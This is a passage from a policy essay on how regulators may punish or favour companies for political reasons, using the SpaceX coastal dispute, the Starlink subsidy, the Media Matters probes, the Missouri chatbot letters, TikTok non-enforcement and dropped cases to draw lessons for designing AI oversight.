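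The Court's final judgment determines how much of the traditional model Congress can use for AI. Under the government's theory, a president could fire members of an AI commission for refusing to punish one of his critics or for ordering one of his friends to withdraw a model. Fixed terms and seats for both parties would offer little protection, because he could dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Under Slaughter's theory, Congress could still create a protected commission. But if judges cannot reinstate its members, a member whom the president fired illegally might win only back pay, while a replacement decided which models to approve.

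A body that tests models and publishes its findings, but cannot block a model's release, would be easier to defend under either theory because it exercises less executive power. Congress can also limit the officials who decide on releases by requiring them to publish their criteria, give reasons and submit to prompt court review. Those duties would apply whether or not the president can fire the official.

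## Officials who cited a company's politics: SpaceX, Media Matters and the chatbot letters

Members of a commission can outvote a colleague who has a grudge against a critic, but this safeguard is weaker when several members share the grudge. In October 2024, several members of a California commission complained about Elon Musk's politics at a public hearing, and the commission then voted against his company, SpaceX. Republican officials have used their powers against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, and against AI companies whose chatbots ranked Donald Trump poorly. None of these disputes was about AI safety, but the officials relied on ordinary enforcement powers that also apply to AI developers, and they spoke more openly about their motives than officials usually do.

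### The coastal commissioners and Elon Musk

The California Coastal Commission regulates the use of land and water along the state's coast. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, launches its Falcon 9 rockets from Vandenberg Space Force Base, northwest of Los Angeles. On October 10, 2024, the commissioners considered an Air Force plan to increase these launches from 36 to 50 a year. Their staff had recommended agreeing to the plan, but the commissioners voted six to four against it.

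SpaceX sued five days later, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) quoted from the hearing. Gretchen Newsom, an alternate commissioner, had read out a statement accusing Musk of "spewing and tweeting political falsehoods". Mike Wilson said Musk had just been "speaking about political retribution on a national stage". Caryl Hart, who chaired the commission, said the concern was "with SpaceX increasing its launches, not with the other companies increasing their launches", which in effect identified the companies SpaceX could compare its treatment with. She added that SpaceX's head had "aggressively injected himself into the Presidential race".

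The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in the Daily Journal's *Musk vows free speech suit against Coastal Commission*, said that denying someone a licence or contract because of their political speech generally violates the First Amendment.

Commissioners also gave reasons that had nothing to do with the election. According to Bloomberg's *California Commissioners Reject Expansion of SpaceX Launches* (2024), they asked why SpaceX had not applied for a permit itself or come to answer their questions, and several worried about working conditions at the company. The meeting also covered damage to wetlands and neighbours' complaints about sonic booms.

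The main legal disagreement was over whether the launches were federal or private. According to Scoggins (2025), in *SpaceX and California Coastal Commission Dispute over Rocket Launches along Central California*, a federal agency carrying out an activity itself may proceed over a state's objection if it finds that the activity fully complies with the state's coastal policies, but when a private company needs a federal permit, only the Secretary of Commerce can override the state. The commission's staff thought SpaceX's launches were private because they mainly served Starlink, the company's satellite internet business. According to the California Coastal Commission's *Staff Report* (2025), the formal reason for the October vote was that the Air Force had not supplied enough information.

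Some evidence suggests that this ground was genuine. In August 2024, weeks after Musk endorsed Trump, the same commission had agreed to let SpaceX increase its launches from six a year to 36, subject to seven conditions. If the commissioners had wanted to punish him for his politics, they would probably have started then. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's leading Democrat, sided with Musk against the commission, as California Insider's *Newsom Says ‘I’m With Elon’ in California Commission’s SpaceX Dispute* reported.

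The California Coastal Commission's treatment of other companies is harder for it to explain. SpaceX said the commission had recently approved up to 60 launches a year by another commercial operator at the base and accepted that they were federal activities. The commission's *Staff Report* (2023) on a new commercial launch site there recommended agreeing to as many as 48. Launch counts are a crude comparison because bigger rockets make more noise, but a rocket's size doesn't affect whether its launch is federal or private. The commission's best answer would be that SpaceX mostly launches its own satellites.

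### An apology but no ruling

The Air Force went ahead with the 50 launches, as federal law allowed, so SpaceX suffered no immediate loss. That nearly ended its lawsuit, because in March 2025 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld tentatively concluded that the company had not yet shown an injury that a court could remedy.

The judge was more receptive to SpaceX at a hearing in May. He doubted that the commissioners had been "simply musing" about Musk, though he did not think the evidence was necessarily "compelling" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk's SpaceX Political Bias Suit on Launches Poised to Advance*). He asked why the commission would not say that it had no plans to enforce a permit requirement against SpaceX. Its lawyer said his clients were "not prepared to go that far". In July the judge dismissed several of the constitutional claims, partly because states have immunity from many lawsuits. He let SpaceX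 continue with its claims about the permit, because the commission could seek daily fines for launching without one (Zimmerman, *Judge narrows SpaceX lawsuit against California Coastal Commission*).

The parties settled in April 2026. In a letter signed by Hart, the commission said the political comments "were irrelevant to the commission's consistency review and were improper", according to Noozhawk's *SpaceX Gets Settlement, Apology in Lawsuit Against Coastal Commission*. The commission also gave up any claim to require a permit for Falcon launches at two sites on the base. Courthouse News' *California Coastal Commission apologizes to SpaceX, settles retaliation lawsuit* reports that the commission promised to ignore the political beliefs, political speech and labour practices of SpaceX and its officers in future decisions. But Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Musk Get Bias Apology From California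 Coastal Agency* (2026) notes that the agreement contained no admission of unlawful conduct.

SpaceX had unusually good evidence, because officials had complained about Musk in public and on the record. It still spent eighteen months in court and never got a ruling that the vote was retaliation. Part of the difficulty is that commissioners can have different reasons for their votes. If the four or so members who complained about Musk all voted no, their votes decided the outcome, but some may also have been voting against sonic booms. An AI developer with the same claim would usually be worse off, because it would have no equivalent of the Air Force to let it continue despite the decision.

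### Starlink's lost subsidy

Musk's defenders make a similar complaint about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), with much weaker evidence. In a 2020 auction of rural internet subsidies, SpaceX won about $885 million over ten years to serve nearly 643,000 homes and businesses in 35 states. Winners then had to file a detailed application, and FCC staff rejected SpaceX's in August 2022. The commissioners upheld the decision in December 2023 by three votes to two, with both Republicans dissenting.

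The majority gave its reasons in the FCC's *Order on Review* (2023). Winners had to show that they were "reasonably capable" of providing download speeds of 100 megabits a second and upload speeds of 20. Tests from 2021 and 2022 showed Starlink below those speeds and getting slower. The company also planned to launch its next satellites on Starship, which had not flown when the staff made their decision and had failed every attempt by the time the commissioners voted. The staff had discussed these problems with Starlink for more than a year before refusing.

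Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters, called the decision part of a "pattern of regulatory harassment". He said President Biden had given agencies "a greenlight to go after" Musk after Musk bought Twitter and began using it to express his political views. As evidence, he cited a November 2022 press conference at which Biden said Musk "is worth being looked at". Carr also listed six federal agencies or prosecutors' offices that had opened investigations into Musk or his companies.

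The dates undermine much of this. The staff turned Starlink down three months before Biden's remark, and before Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, so the remark could at most explain why the commissioners declined to reverse the staff. The FCC also cancelled more than $1.3 billion for another bidder, LTD Broadband, in the same announcement, according to Community Networks' *LTD and Starlink Booted from Rural Digital Opportunity Fund by FCC*. Musk runs a carmaker, a rocket company and a social network, and so deals with a lot of regulators. Six investigations therefore do not necessarily show a campaign against him.

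Carr's technical objections were better. The programme did not require Starlink to serve anyone until the end of 2025, when it had to reach 40 per cent of the locations. He wrote that winners who had not yet laid any cable would have scored zero on a speed test, but the FCC had not held that against them. Simington (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, agreed that the majority was holding the company to its 2025 targets three years early. The majority answered that someone had to predict whether Starlink would be ready, and that the company had not suggested better data.

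Both positions are reasonable, and the FCC may have been too pessimistic. But officials can misjudge a new technology without caring about its owner's politics, and the FCC could point to a published standard and a long written record. AI regulators will have to make similar forecasts about models that change every few months, and companies that lose will be tempted to blame politics for those decisions too.

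### Media Matters and the cost of being investigated

Media Matters for America is a left-leaning non-profit organisation that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that X, formerly Twitter, was showing advertisements for Apple, IBM and other large companies beside antisemitic posts. Stephen Miller, an adviser to Trump, urged state attorneys general to act. The Republican attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations and made what the ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* calls "onerous demands". Federal judges in Washington temporarily blocked both investigations after finding that they were probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and in May 2025 an appeals court upheld the order against Texas.

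By then the FTC had begun its own inquiry. On May 20, 2025, it sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. According to a later D.C. Circuit order (2025), the FTC requested the group's budgets and financial statements, its studies of social media advertising, and the data and computer code needed to reproduce those studies. The FTC also requested communications with anyone about requests to label content as hate speech or misinformation.

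A demand like this is expensive even if the agency never finds a breach. The recipient must hire lawyers, search years of email and decide what to withhold, while its staff and sources wonder who will read what they wrote. If the agency then drops the matter, nobody reimburses the recipient. Inquiries therefore appeal to an official who wants to silence a critic, because opening one takes much less evidence than winning a case.

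An FTC civil investigative demand also used to be hard to challenge. The FTC cannot punish anyone for ignoring one until a court enforces it, so the government could argue that the demand had not yet hurt anyone and that Media Matters should wait. The group sued in June anyway. In August a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the FTC had probably acted with "retaliatory animus" and that the article about X was "quintessential First Amendment activity", as Media Matters quotes the ruling.

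Some of the evidence of retaliation came from the FTC's own chairman, Andrew Ferguson. According to the ACLU, he and others said publicly that the investigation was aimed at "progressives" and "leftists" who wanted to "silence conservative voices". The ACLU supported Media Matters in court, so it is not a neutral source, but the judge also thought retaliation was likely.

The FTC did have a legitimate subject to investigate. Competing companies that agree to boycott a supplier may be breaking antitrust law, even if they have good reasons to dislike the supplier. A watchdog's emails might show how such an agreement came about. In October 2025 two appeals judges refused to suspend the injunction, but a third, Justin Walker, dissented, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*.

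*DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges hearing the full appeal "tore into" the FTC's lawyer on April 13, 2026. Three days later the FTC withdrew the demand and asked the court to dismiss its appeal. It said a settlement with three advertising agencies had "resolved the issues related to Media Matters", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The settlement suggests the wider inquiry was more than a pretext. It also suggests the FTC needed Media Matters' budgets and computer code less than it had claimed, since it resolved the matter without enforcing the demand.

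Media Matters at first indicated that it would oppose the dismissal, accusing the FTC of trying to "avoid an adverse decision". It now calls the outcome a complete victory. Still, eleven months passed between the FTC's demand and its withdrawal. An agency that withdraws before a ruling also avoids a precedent that would bind it in later cases.

Other targets may now find it easier to get into court early. Around the end of April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a conservative anti-abortion charity that had challenged a subpoena from the attorney general in New Jersey's Democratic administration. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market group, says the justices recognised unanimously that a subpoena can itself cause First Amendment harm. The ruling thus also strengthened the legal position of a liberal group investigated by Republicans.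 The foundation also cites *Axon v. FTC*, a 2023 decision that it reads as letting companies bring constitutional challenges before the agency tries to enforce its demand.

### Chatbots that ranked Trump last

On July 9, 2025, Andrew Bailey, the Missouri attorney general who had investigated Media Matters, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Most put Trump last and one refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025). Bailey (2025) began his letter to Microsoft with Mark Twain's line about getting the facts first and distorting them afterwards, and said that AI was now modernising the distortion.

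He relied on Missouri's consumer-protection law, which forbids deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies sold their chatbots as tools that "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web" (quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*) and then gave users biased opinions. He gave the companies until July 23 to hand over internal records on how they chose their data and trained their models, according to Particle.news' *Missouri AG Launches Probe Into AI Chatbots' Trump Antisemitism Rankings*.

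This could be a sound use of the law if a company advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one party. That would mislead customers, and somebody should be able to investigate it. Bailey's evidence fell far short of showing this. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion that no measurement could prove false. JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low* says the chatbots had mentioned Trump's use of the word "shylock" and his link to Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist. Bailey thought they should have given more weight to the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states. Reasonable people might agree with him, but a company doesn't deceive its customers by weighing a president's record differently from the attorney general.

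He would also have had to show that the companies had broken a promise. They warn users that chatbots make mistakes, and he came up with the description of chatbots as simple finders of fact himself. A single question from an advocacy group proves little about a model's general leanings, since slightly different wording can change the answer.

It is also unclear why only four companies received letters. The test had included Grok, from Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Bailey could say he had no complaint against those two if they ranked Trump higher, but then he was choosing his targets by how their products ranked one politician, which is close to the definition of viewpoint discrimination. He was also asking AI companies to suppress an opinion, and Platformer points out that this conflicted with a Republican campaign in Congress that same week against tech companies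 for suppressing conservative opinions.

Bailey does not appear to have sued any of the four before he left office in September 2025 for a senior job at the FBI, but the letters may still have had an effect. A developer that wants to avoid a document search and a fight with a state can train its next model to describe the president more favourably, or to decline questions about him. Few outsiders would notice, and the company would have no reason to tell them. Media Matters' reporters would know if their editors began avoiding a subject, but a chatbot's users would find a similar change harder to detect because they have no earlier draft to compare with its answers.

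### Motives that officials keep to themselves

In each of the stronger cases here, the evidence of bias was what officials themselves had said or written. The commissioners discussed Musk's politics at a recorded hearing, and Ferguson and his allies talked about "leftists". Bailey wrote in an official document that he objected to a political ranking. Officials' own words had also helped Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon before Judge Lin. In the Starlink case, nobody in the FCC's majority said anything comparable, so Carr had to argue from a president's remark and a list of investigations.

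A careful official can learn from this to say less. In August 2025, while SpaceX's lawsuit was still pending, the coastal commissioners considered a plan for up to 95 Falcon 9 launches and five launches of the larger Falcon Heavy each year. They objected again, citing missing information about noise, sonic booms and wildlife. Hart complained that there were "a number of unanswered questions", according to the Santa Barbara Independent. The plan was twice as large as the previous one, so the objection may well have been sincere. But commissioners who still resented Musk would also have had good reason to give the same explanation.

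For this reason, a rule telling officials to ignore politics does little by itself, and an apology for having mentioned politics does little either. How officials treated similar companies and when they made their decisions matter more, because they cannot change those facts afterwards. The commission would have had to explain its treatment of other launch operators even if no member had mentioned the election, and the date of the staff's decision is the best answer to Carr's theory about Starlink.

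### Elected attorneys general and AI safety laws

Bailey could question four AI companies without a new statute because states have general laws against deceptive business practices, and an attorney general can usually demand documents under them before showing a judge any evidence. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many of these officials go on to run for governor or the Senate. A company that offers its chatbot nationwide therefore faces dozens of possible investigators from both parties. Aligning itself with one party, even the one that holds the White House, will not protect it from attorneys general of the other.

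Newer laws give these officials a direct role in AI safety. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish the safety framework they follow and to report serious incidents to the state. It also bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

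The law limits favouritism in some ways. Developers write their own frameworks, so an attorney general who accuses a developer of breaking its promises has to point to a sentence it published. A judge, not the attorney general, decides whether to impose the penalty. The law also gives the attorney general no power to take a model off the market, which the Commerce Department in effect did to Anthropic's in June 2026.

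A politician can still choose targets. Deciding whether a statement about risk is misleading takes the same kind of judgment Bailey claimed to be making, although SB 53 limits it to catastrophic risks, which don't include how a chatbot ranks presidents. Answering questions about its framework could cost a developer a lot of money even if it is never sued. And because only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, one who likes a developer, or hopes for its executives' support in the next election, can protect it by doing nothing.

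### Whether joint action by both parties helps

Attorneys general often investigate companies together, and some of these coalitions include both parties. In August 2025, a month after Bailey's letters, 44 attorneys general wrote jointly to AI companies about chatbots that held sexualised conversations with children. A company would struggle to call that letter a partisan attack, because both Republicans and Democrats signed it.

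Joint action by officials of both parties helps screen out partisan cases. It is hard to imagine a Democratic attorney general signing a letter that complained about Trump's place in a ranking, or a Republican joining a case against SpaceX that mentioned Musk's campaigning. The investigations of Media Matters had no such check, because both states that opened them were Republican-led. A coalition also has to agree on the facts and legal claims, which makes it harder to build a case around one official's irritation. Smaller states in a coalition can also rely on another state's technical staff, which matters when the evidence is a model's test results.

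It would be a mistake to require attorneys general to act with a colleague from the other party in every case. Either party could protect a favoured developer by refusing to join, and a dangerous flaw might need attention before 44 offices had agreed on a letter. Both parties can also dislike the same company for what it says, so their agreement would not show that the action was fair. A lighter rule would let one state act alone but require it to publish its reasons and say how it had treated other developers with the same problem. Under that rule, Bailey would have had to explain why he left out two of the six chatbots.

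Neither approach does much to stop an attorney general from quietly leaving a friendly company alone. Other states can sometimes act under their own consumer-protection laws, but they cannot sue under SB 53 because California gave that power only to its elected attorney general.

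## Favour through non-enforcement: the TikTok law and dropped cases

A 2024 federal statute required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the video app's American business or lose access to the US market. Like California in SB 53, Congress relied on a single enforcer, in this case the US Attorney General. The Supreme Court upheld the statute on January 17, 2025. Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. The department took no public action under it in the following year, while the administration arranged a sale to investors who included some of Trump's supporters. The statute does not regulate AI models, but an AI safety law might work in much the same way, with Congress identifying a security risk in software, setting a deadline and relying on the executive to act.

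### What the law required

The law barred app stores and internet hosts from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok unless ByteDance, its Chinese parent, completed a "qualified divestiture", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024). A sale qualified only if the president found that it would end a foreign adversary's control of the app and any operational relationship between the two. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the parties had identified a path to a sale, made significant progress and signed binding agreements.

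A company that broke the law risked a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million of them, so the maximum was about $850 billion.

Under the law, the Attorney General "shall pursue enforcement" if an investigation finds a violation. The Congressional Research Service describes the Attorney General as authorised to investigate, while people who later sued argued that the law required an investigation. If investigating is optional, an Attorney General who never opens an investigation never has a duty to enforce.

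TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment. According to Justia's summary of *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court found the law content-neutral and justified by the government's interest in stopping China from collecting Americans' sensitive data. The ban took effect on January 19, two days after the ruling.

### A year of postponements

Trump took office on January 20 and that day signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025). He told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, and never to penalise anyone for what they did in that period. He complained that the deadline fell a day before his inauguration, which left him no time to review the intelligence or negotiate. That is a fair reason for a short pause, but he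 did not use the extension Congress had provided.

Apple and Google were not reassured. The Justice Department wrote to them on January 30, and both wrote back. On February 11, Pam Bondi, the new Attorney General, replied that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the 75 days (Bondi, 2025, *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*). TikTok returned to their app stores on February 13, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*.

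They had reason to want more than a promise. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to Trump that the government has five years to sue over a violation. A president who takes office in January 2029 could therefore still sue over what Apple did in the spring of 2025.

Trump postponed enforcement again on April 4, June 19, September 16 and September 25. The last order gave ByteDance 120 days to complete a sale, which closed on January 22, 2026, a day before the deadline. Fortune (2025) reported that ByteDance signed binding agreements with the main buyers only in December, so Trump would have struggled to meet the conditions for even the single extension the law allowed.

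### The legal theory

Bondi explained her legal theory in letters dated April 5, collected in the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025). Article II of the Constitution makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy, and Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with those duties. Bondi concluded that the law was "properly read not to infringe upon" them. She told Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others that they had "committed no violation".

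A prosecutor who declines a case usually leaves open whether anyone broke the law. Bondi declared that the companies had not broken it, although they were doing what it prohibited. She attributed this conclusion to her "review of the facts and circumstances", but Trump had ordered the Attorney General in January to send letters saying the companies had not broken the law. The conclusion therefore came before the review, as it did in the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

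Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that judges may read a law narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only if its wording is ambiguous, and that the TikTok law's wording is unambiguous. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. In a case about recognising Jerusalem's status, the Supreme Court let a president override Congress on foreign affairs, but it limited that ruling to the recognition of foreign states and their borders. Rozenshtein also doubts that Bondi's waivers would bind a later administration.

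The government's best reply is that presidents have always had some discretion over when to enforce a law, and that pausing enforcement during talks with China is a foreign policy judgment. This is a stronger defence of the first 75 days than of the following nine months, and it does not support Bondi's claim that there was no violation. If courts accepted her theory, a president could set aside an AI safety law by finding that withdrawing a favoured company's model would weaken the United States against China.

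Bondi's letters were not public at first. Anthony Tan, a software engineer who owned shares in Google's parent company, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. He was told that the Attorney General's office had "no records", according to *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok* (Tan, 2025). He eventually obtained the letters, and they became public in July.

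### Who gained

ByteDance kept its American business running for a year after the ban took effect. It now owns 19.9 per cent of the joint venture that runs the app in the United States, while Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX own 15 per cent each. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists smaller shareholders, including Michael Dell's family office and an affiliate of the trading firm Susquehanna. Besides gaining a stake, Oracle benefited from the non-enforcement of penalties it faced for hosting TikTok's data when the ban took effect.

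OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026) reports that some of the buyers had helped raise money for Trump's campaign or invested in his family's businesses. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal* describes Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, as an ally of Trump, and Dell as a financial backer of the children's savings scheme named after Trump.

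The investors will also pay the government about $10 billion, according to a report relayed by Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026). Reuters reports that they paid $2.5 billion of this at closing, and that Vice President JD Vance had valued the new company at about $14 billion. Officials justified the fee by citing Trump's part in saving the app and guiding the talks with China. But the fee gave the government a financial interest in approving the sale when the president was responsible for deciding whether it satisfied the law.

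He had made that decision on September 25. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* says that Vance led a review by six departments and offices, that the new company would control the algorithm, and that American partners would monitor its retraining. ByteDance's share would stay below 20 per cent. Those are real safeguards, but TikTok's global business still runs advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States, and its chief executive sits on the new company's board. Whether those ties amount to an "operational relationship" is a serious legal question. Fortune (2026) found that, apart from the ownership, the arrangement largely follows a proposal that ByteDance made in 2023, before Congress passed the law.

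### How far this was favouritism

The suspension itself does not look partisan. Trump excused every app store and host, whatever its politics, and published his orders and his reasons. He could also argue that Congress had wanted a sale more than a ban, and that he delivered one without cutting 170 million people off from TikTok.

The choice of buyers is more suspicious. Congress had set criteria for an acceptable sale but none for choosing between bidders who met them, and the administration published none either. The plaintiffs in a current lawsuit allege that Trump turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because its backers had not contributed to him. If so, comparing their treatment with the winners' would be an ideal way to test for favouritism. The allegation is unproved, and differences in the bids' sources of financing or terms on data might explain the choice. The departments'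 recommendations to Trump would help show whether they did.

The delay may also have made favouritism easier. The law's timetable required ByteDance to sell quickly or leave. Instead, Trump decided every few months whether to let it stay, so he could wait for a buyer he liked.

### Why almost nobody could sue

The suspension benefited the companies that might have broken the law, as well as TikTok's users. Congress had let only the Attorney General enforce the law, and Trump called any attempt by a state or private party to do so an "encroachment" on his powers. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts presume that they cannot review a refusal to enforce. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges to the law or to decisions under it, and a challenger must first show a concrete injury. A rival such as Meta might have shown that it lost advertising to TikTok, but a large technology company has many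 reasons not to sue a president.

Tan and another engineer, Garrett Reid, went to court in March 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, they said the unlawful sale had hurt their investments in TikTok's competitors, Alphabet and Meta. A former ByteDance employee joined them in April, saying the deal had reduced the value of his shares and caused him to lose his job. They asked the D.C. Circuit to declare the extensions and the approval unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate.

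The government replied that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company, that these losses were speculative, and that a third party had dismissed the employee. It also said the case came too late, because challengers had 90 days from the September 25 order, which it considered the last decision a court could review. By that count, the deadline passed around Christmas, four weeks before the sale closed. The petitioners count the 90 days from January 22. In July the court left the government's objections to the judges who will decide the case, and it had not ruled by mid-November.

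The employee probably has the strongest claim of injury, since losing a job is more concrete than a fall in a share price. But even if he wins, a court is unlikely to unwind a sale that closed long ago. A careful president could ensure that most challenges to non-enforcement come either before anyone can show harm or too late to change anything.

### Counting the dropped cases

Critics of the administration see a wider pattern of leniency toward technology companies. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, tracks federal cases that officials have dropped. Its August 2025 report, *Deleting Tech Enforcement*, found that the administration had withdrawn or halted actions against 165 corporations in six months, a quarter of them technology companies. The report also estimated that the sector had spent $1.2 billion on political influence during and since the 2024 elections. Particle News gives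 the technology figures as 47 investigations and cases withdrawn or halted, out of 142 inherited from the Biden administration.

Public Citizen works from publicly known cases and checks what became of them. The total in its earlier release, *Enforcement Actions Against Over 100 Corporations Stopped by Trump*, combines very different kinds of cases. Of the 109 stopped actions, officials had formally ended 41 and frozen 68, and a frozen case can start again. Forty-five of the 109 were Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cases, nearly all of that agency's publicly known ones. Officials who stop almost all of an agency's work may be abandoning consumers, but they are not favouring donors over other companies.

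Something similar may explain many of the technology cases. Cryptocurrency companies account for almost half of those dropped, according to Particle News. Gizmodo reports that Rick Claypool, who wrote the August report, told 404 Media that officials were "dropping categories of cases". That fits a change of policy on cryptocurrency, though a president might also adopt such a policy to please an industry that funds him. Claypool added that many of the cases began during Trump's first term, which makes it harder to dismiss them as a Democratic vendetta.

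Large companies also donate more and face more investigations. Suppose officials inherit cases against 50 large companies, 40 of them donors, and 50 small ones, 10 of them donors. Without looking at donations, they drop half the large companies' cases because they dislike the rules involved, and a tenth of the small companies' cases. They would then have dropped 21 of the 50 donors' cases but only 9 of the other 50. Donors would seem more than twice as likely to escape, even though officials treated donors and non-donors of the same size identically.

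A useful study would therefore compare donors with non-donors of similar size that faced similar charges from the same agency, and would include the cases that officials continued. Public Citizen's totals do not make this comparison, but they establish that enforcement fell sharply and give investigators a list of cases to examine.

A report from Senator Murphy's office instead examines eight cases in detail. Murphy is a Democrat and calls them "corporate pardons", so his selection is hardly neutral, but he rightly excludes general changes in the law. Public Citizen's list includes a case that might be worth examining in the same way, a civil-rights action against SpaceX that the Justice Department dropped. Dropping the case looks suspicious because Elon Musk is close to the president. It would look much more suspicious if there were evidence that the department kept pursuing the same charge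 against companies without such connections.

### Donations and the AI reporting rule

The Lever, an investigative news site, made a similar argument about AI in September 2026. According to Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), the Biden administration proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring AI companies to report regularly on their work, which officials said would help prevent "dangerous accidents". In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Less than three months later, the Trump administration formally withdrew the rule. The Lever also lists earlier gifts from Musk, from two investors in OpenAI and from a company linked to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and documents a lobbying campaign against the rule.

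The administration had opposed such rules well before Brockman's gift, although the order of events is suggestive. In Paris in February 2025, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes opposition to AI regulation as a cornerstone of the administration's agenda. Brockman may have donated because he liked that policy. It is also hard to find an AI policy that no donor wanted, since Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* tracks more than $207 million from the industry to 851 federal candidates and committees in the 2026 election cycle.

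The rule had also never taken effect, so officials did not excuse anyone from it. Its withdrawal spared every developer, including Anthropic, which the Pentagon blacklisted a few months later. If the donations influenced the decision, this would be closer to regulatory capture than to partisan favouritism. Stronger evidence of a trade would be a message linking the donations to the rule, or a draft from before the donations showing that officials had intended to keep it.

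### Remedies for inaction

Congress had already put a mandatory duty and a deadline in the TikTok law, but the weakness was that the Attorney General had to enforce it only after finding a violation. An AI law could require an investigation within, say, 30 days of an event that the Attorney General does not control, such as a testing laboratory's report that a model has crossed a published threshold. It could then require a written decision by a fixed date. A court can more readily order an official to make an overdue decision than tell the official what to decide. Such a duty would produce reasons that others could examine, though it would not guarantee enforcement.

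Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for 25 days, even though the president had said he would not enforce the law, because a later president might. They restored it after Bondi purported to give up the government's claims. Congress could preserve this reason for caution by forbidding such waivers unless a court approves them, and by giving the government long enough to sue that the decision passes to another administration. But a company that relied in good faith on the government's promise could then face a ruinous penalty under a hostile successor. It would be fairer to waive only the penalties for conduct before the successor gave notice.

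**Reports to Congress** take little effort, and they would have helped with Bondi's letters, which an engineer had to obtain through records requests. A law could require the Justice Department to publish any promise not to enforce within a few days, with its reasons and the names of other companies in the same position. But a report has no effect if Congress ignores it. The TikTok law required the president to certify to Congress that he had met the conditions for an extension. He postponed enforcement five times, and the lawsuit alleges that he never made that certification, according to Net Influencer.

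Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read files and interview staff, so they could compare a dropped case with those that officials continued, which is evidence that Public Citizen lacks. But they can only recommend action, and the president can dismiss them. They would be most useful if Congress required them to review a sample of closed cases every year, because a review could then begin without anyone having to accuse a favoured company.

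Private suits would put enforcement beyond the president's control. Congress could let a company that obeyed the rule sue a competitor that did not, or sue the agency for failing to decide on time. It would still have to limit who can sue, because the Constitution requires a real injury and because rivals and political groups could otherwise use lawsuits to pursue grudges or partisan aims, including by demanding a developer's internal records.

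A second enforcer, such as a group of state attorneys general, would probably do most to stop a president from protecting a friend. Trump could claim exclusive authority over the TikTok law because Congress had named only the Attorney General. But each added enforcer might also pursue a company for its politics, as Andrew Bailey's letters about chatbots showed. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the states act only after the federal deadline passes without a reasoned decision, and only on the violation the laboratory reported. For a rule that depends on secret intelligence, an independent federal body would be a better second enforcer than the states, if the president could not fire its members for acting.

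## Merger review: AT&T, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the statistical studies

Merger law has the second enforcer that the TikTok law lacked. Large companies that want to combine must notify the federal government, and either the Justice Department or the FTC reviews the deal. If the agency thinks the deal would substantially lessen competition, it can sue to block it under the Clayton Act of 1914. States can sue as well, and when the Justice Department settles a merger suit, a judge must approve the terms. Officials have also reviewed thousands of mergers over the decades, which gives economists a record to check for political bias that AI regulation doesn't have.

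### AT&T and the president's quarrel with CNN

In 2016 the telecoms company AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner for about $85 billion. Time Warner owned CNN, a news channel Donald Trump disliked, and he promised during his campaign to block the deal (CNN, *Judge blocks AT&T's request to see White House communications*, 2018). The Justice Department sued to stop it on November 20, 2017, ten months into his presidency.

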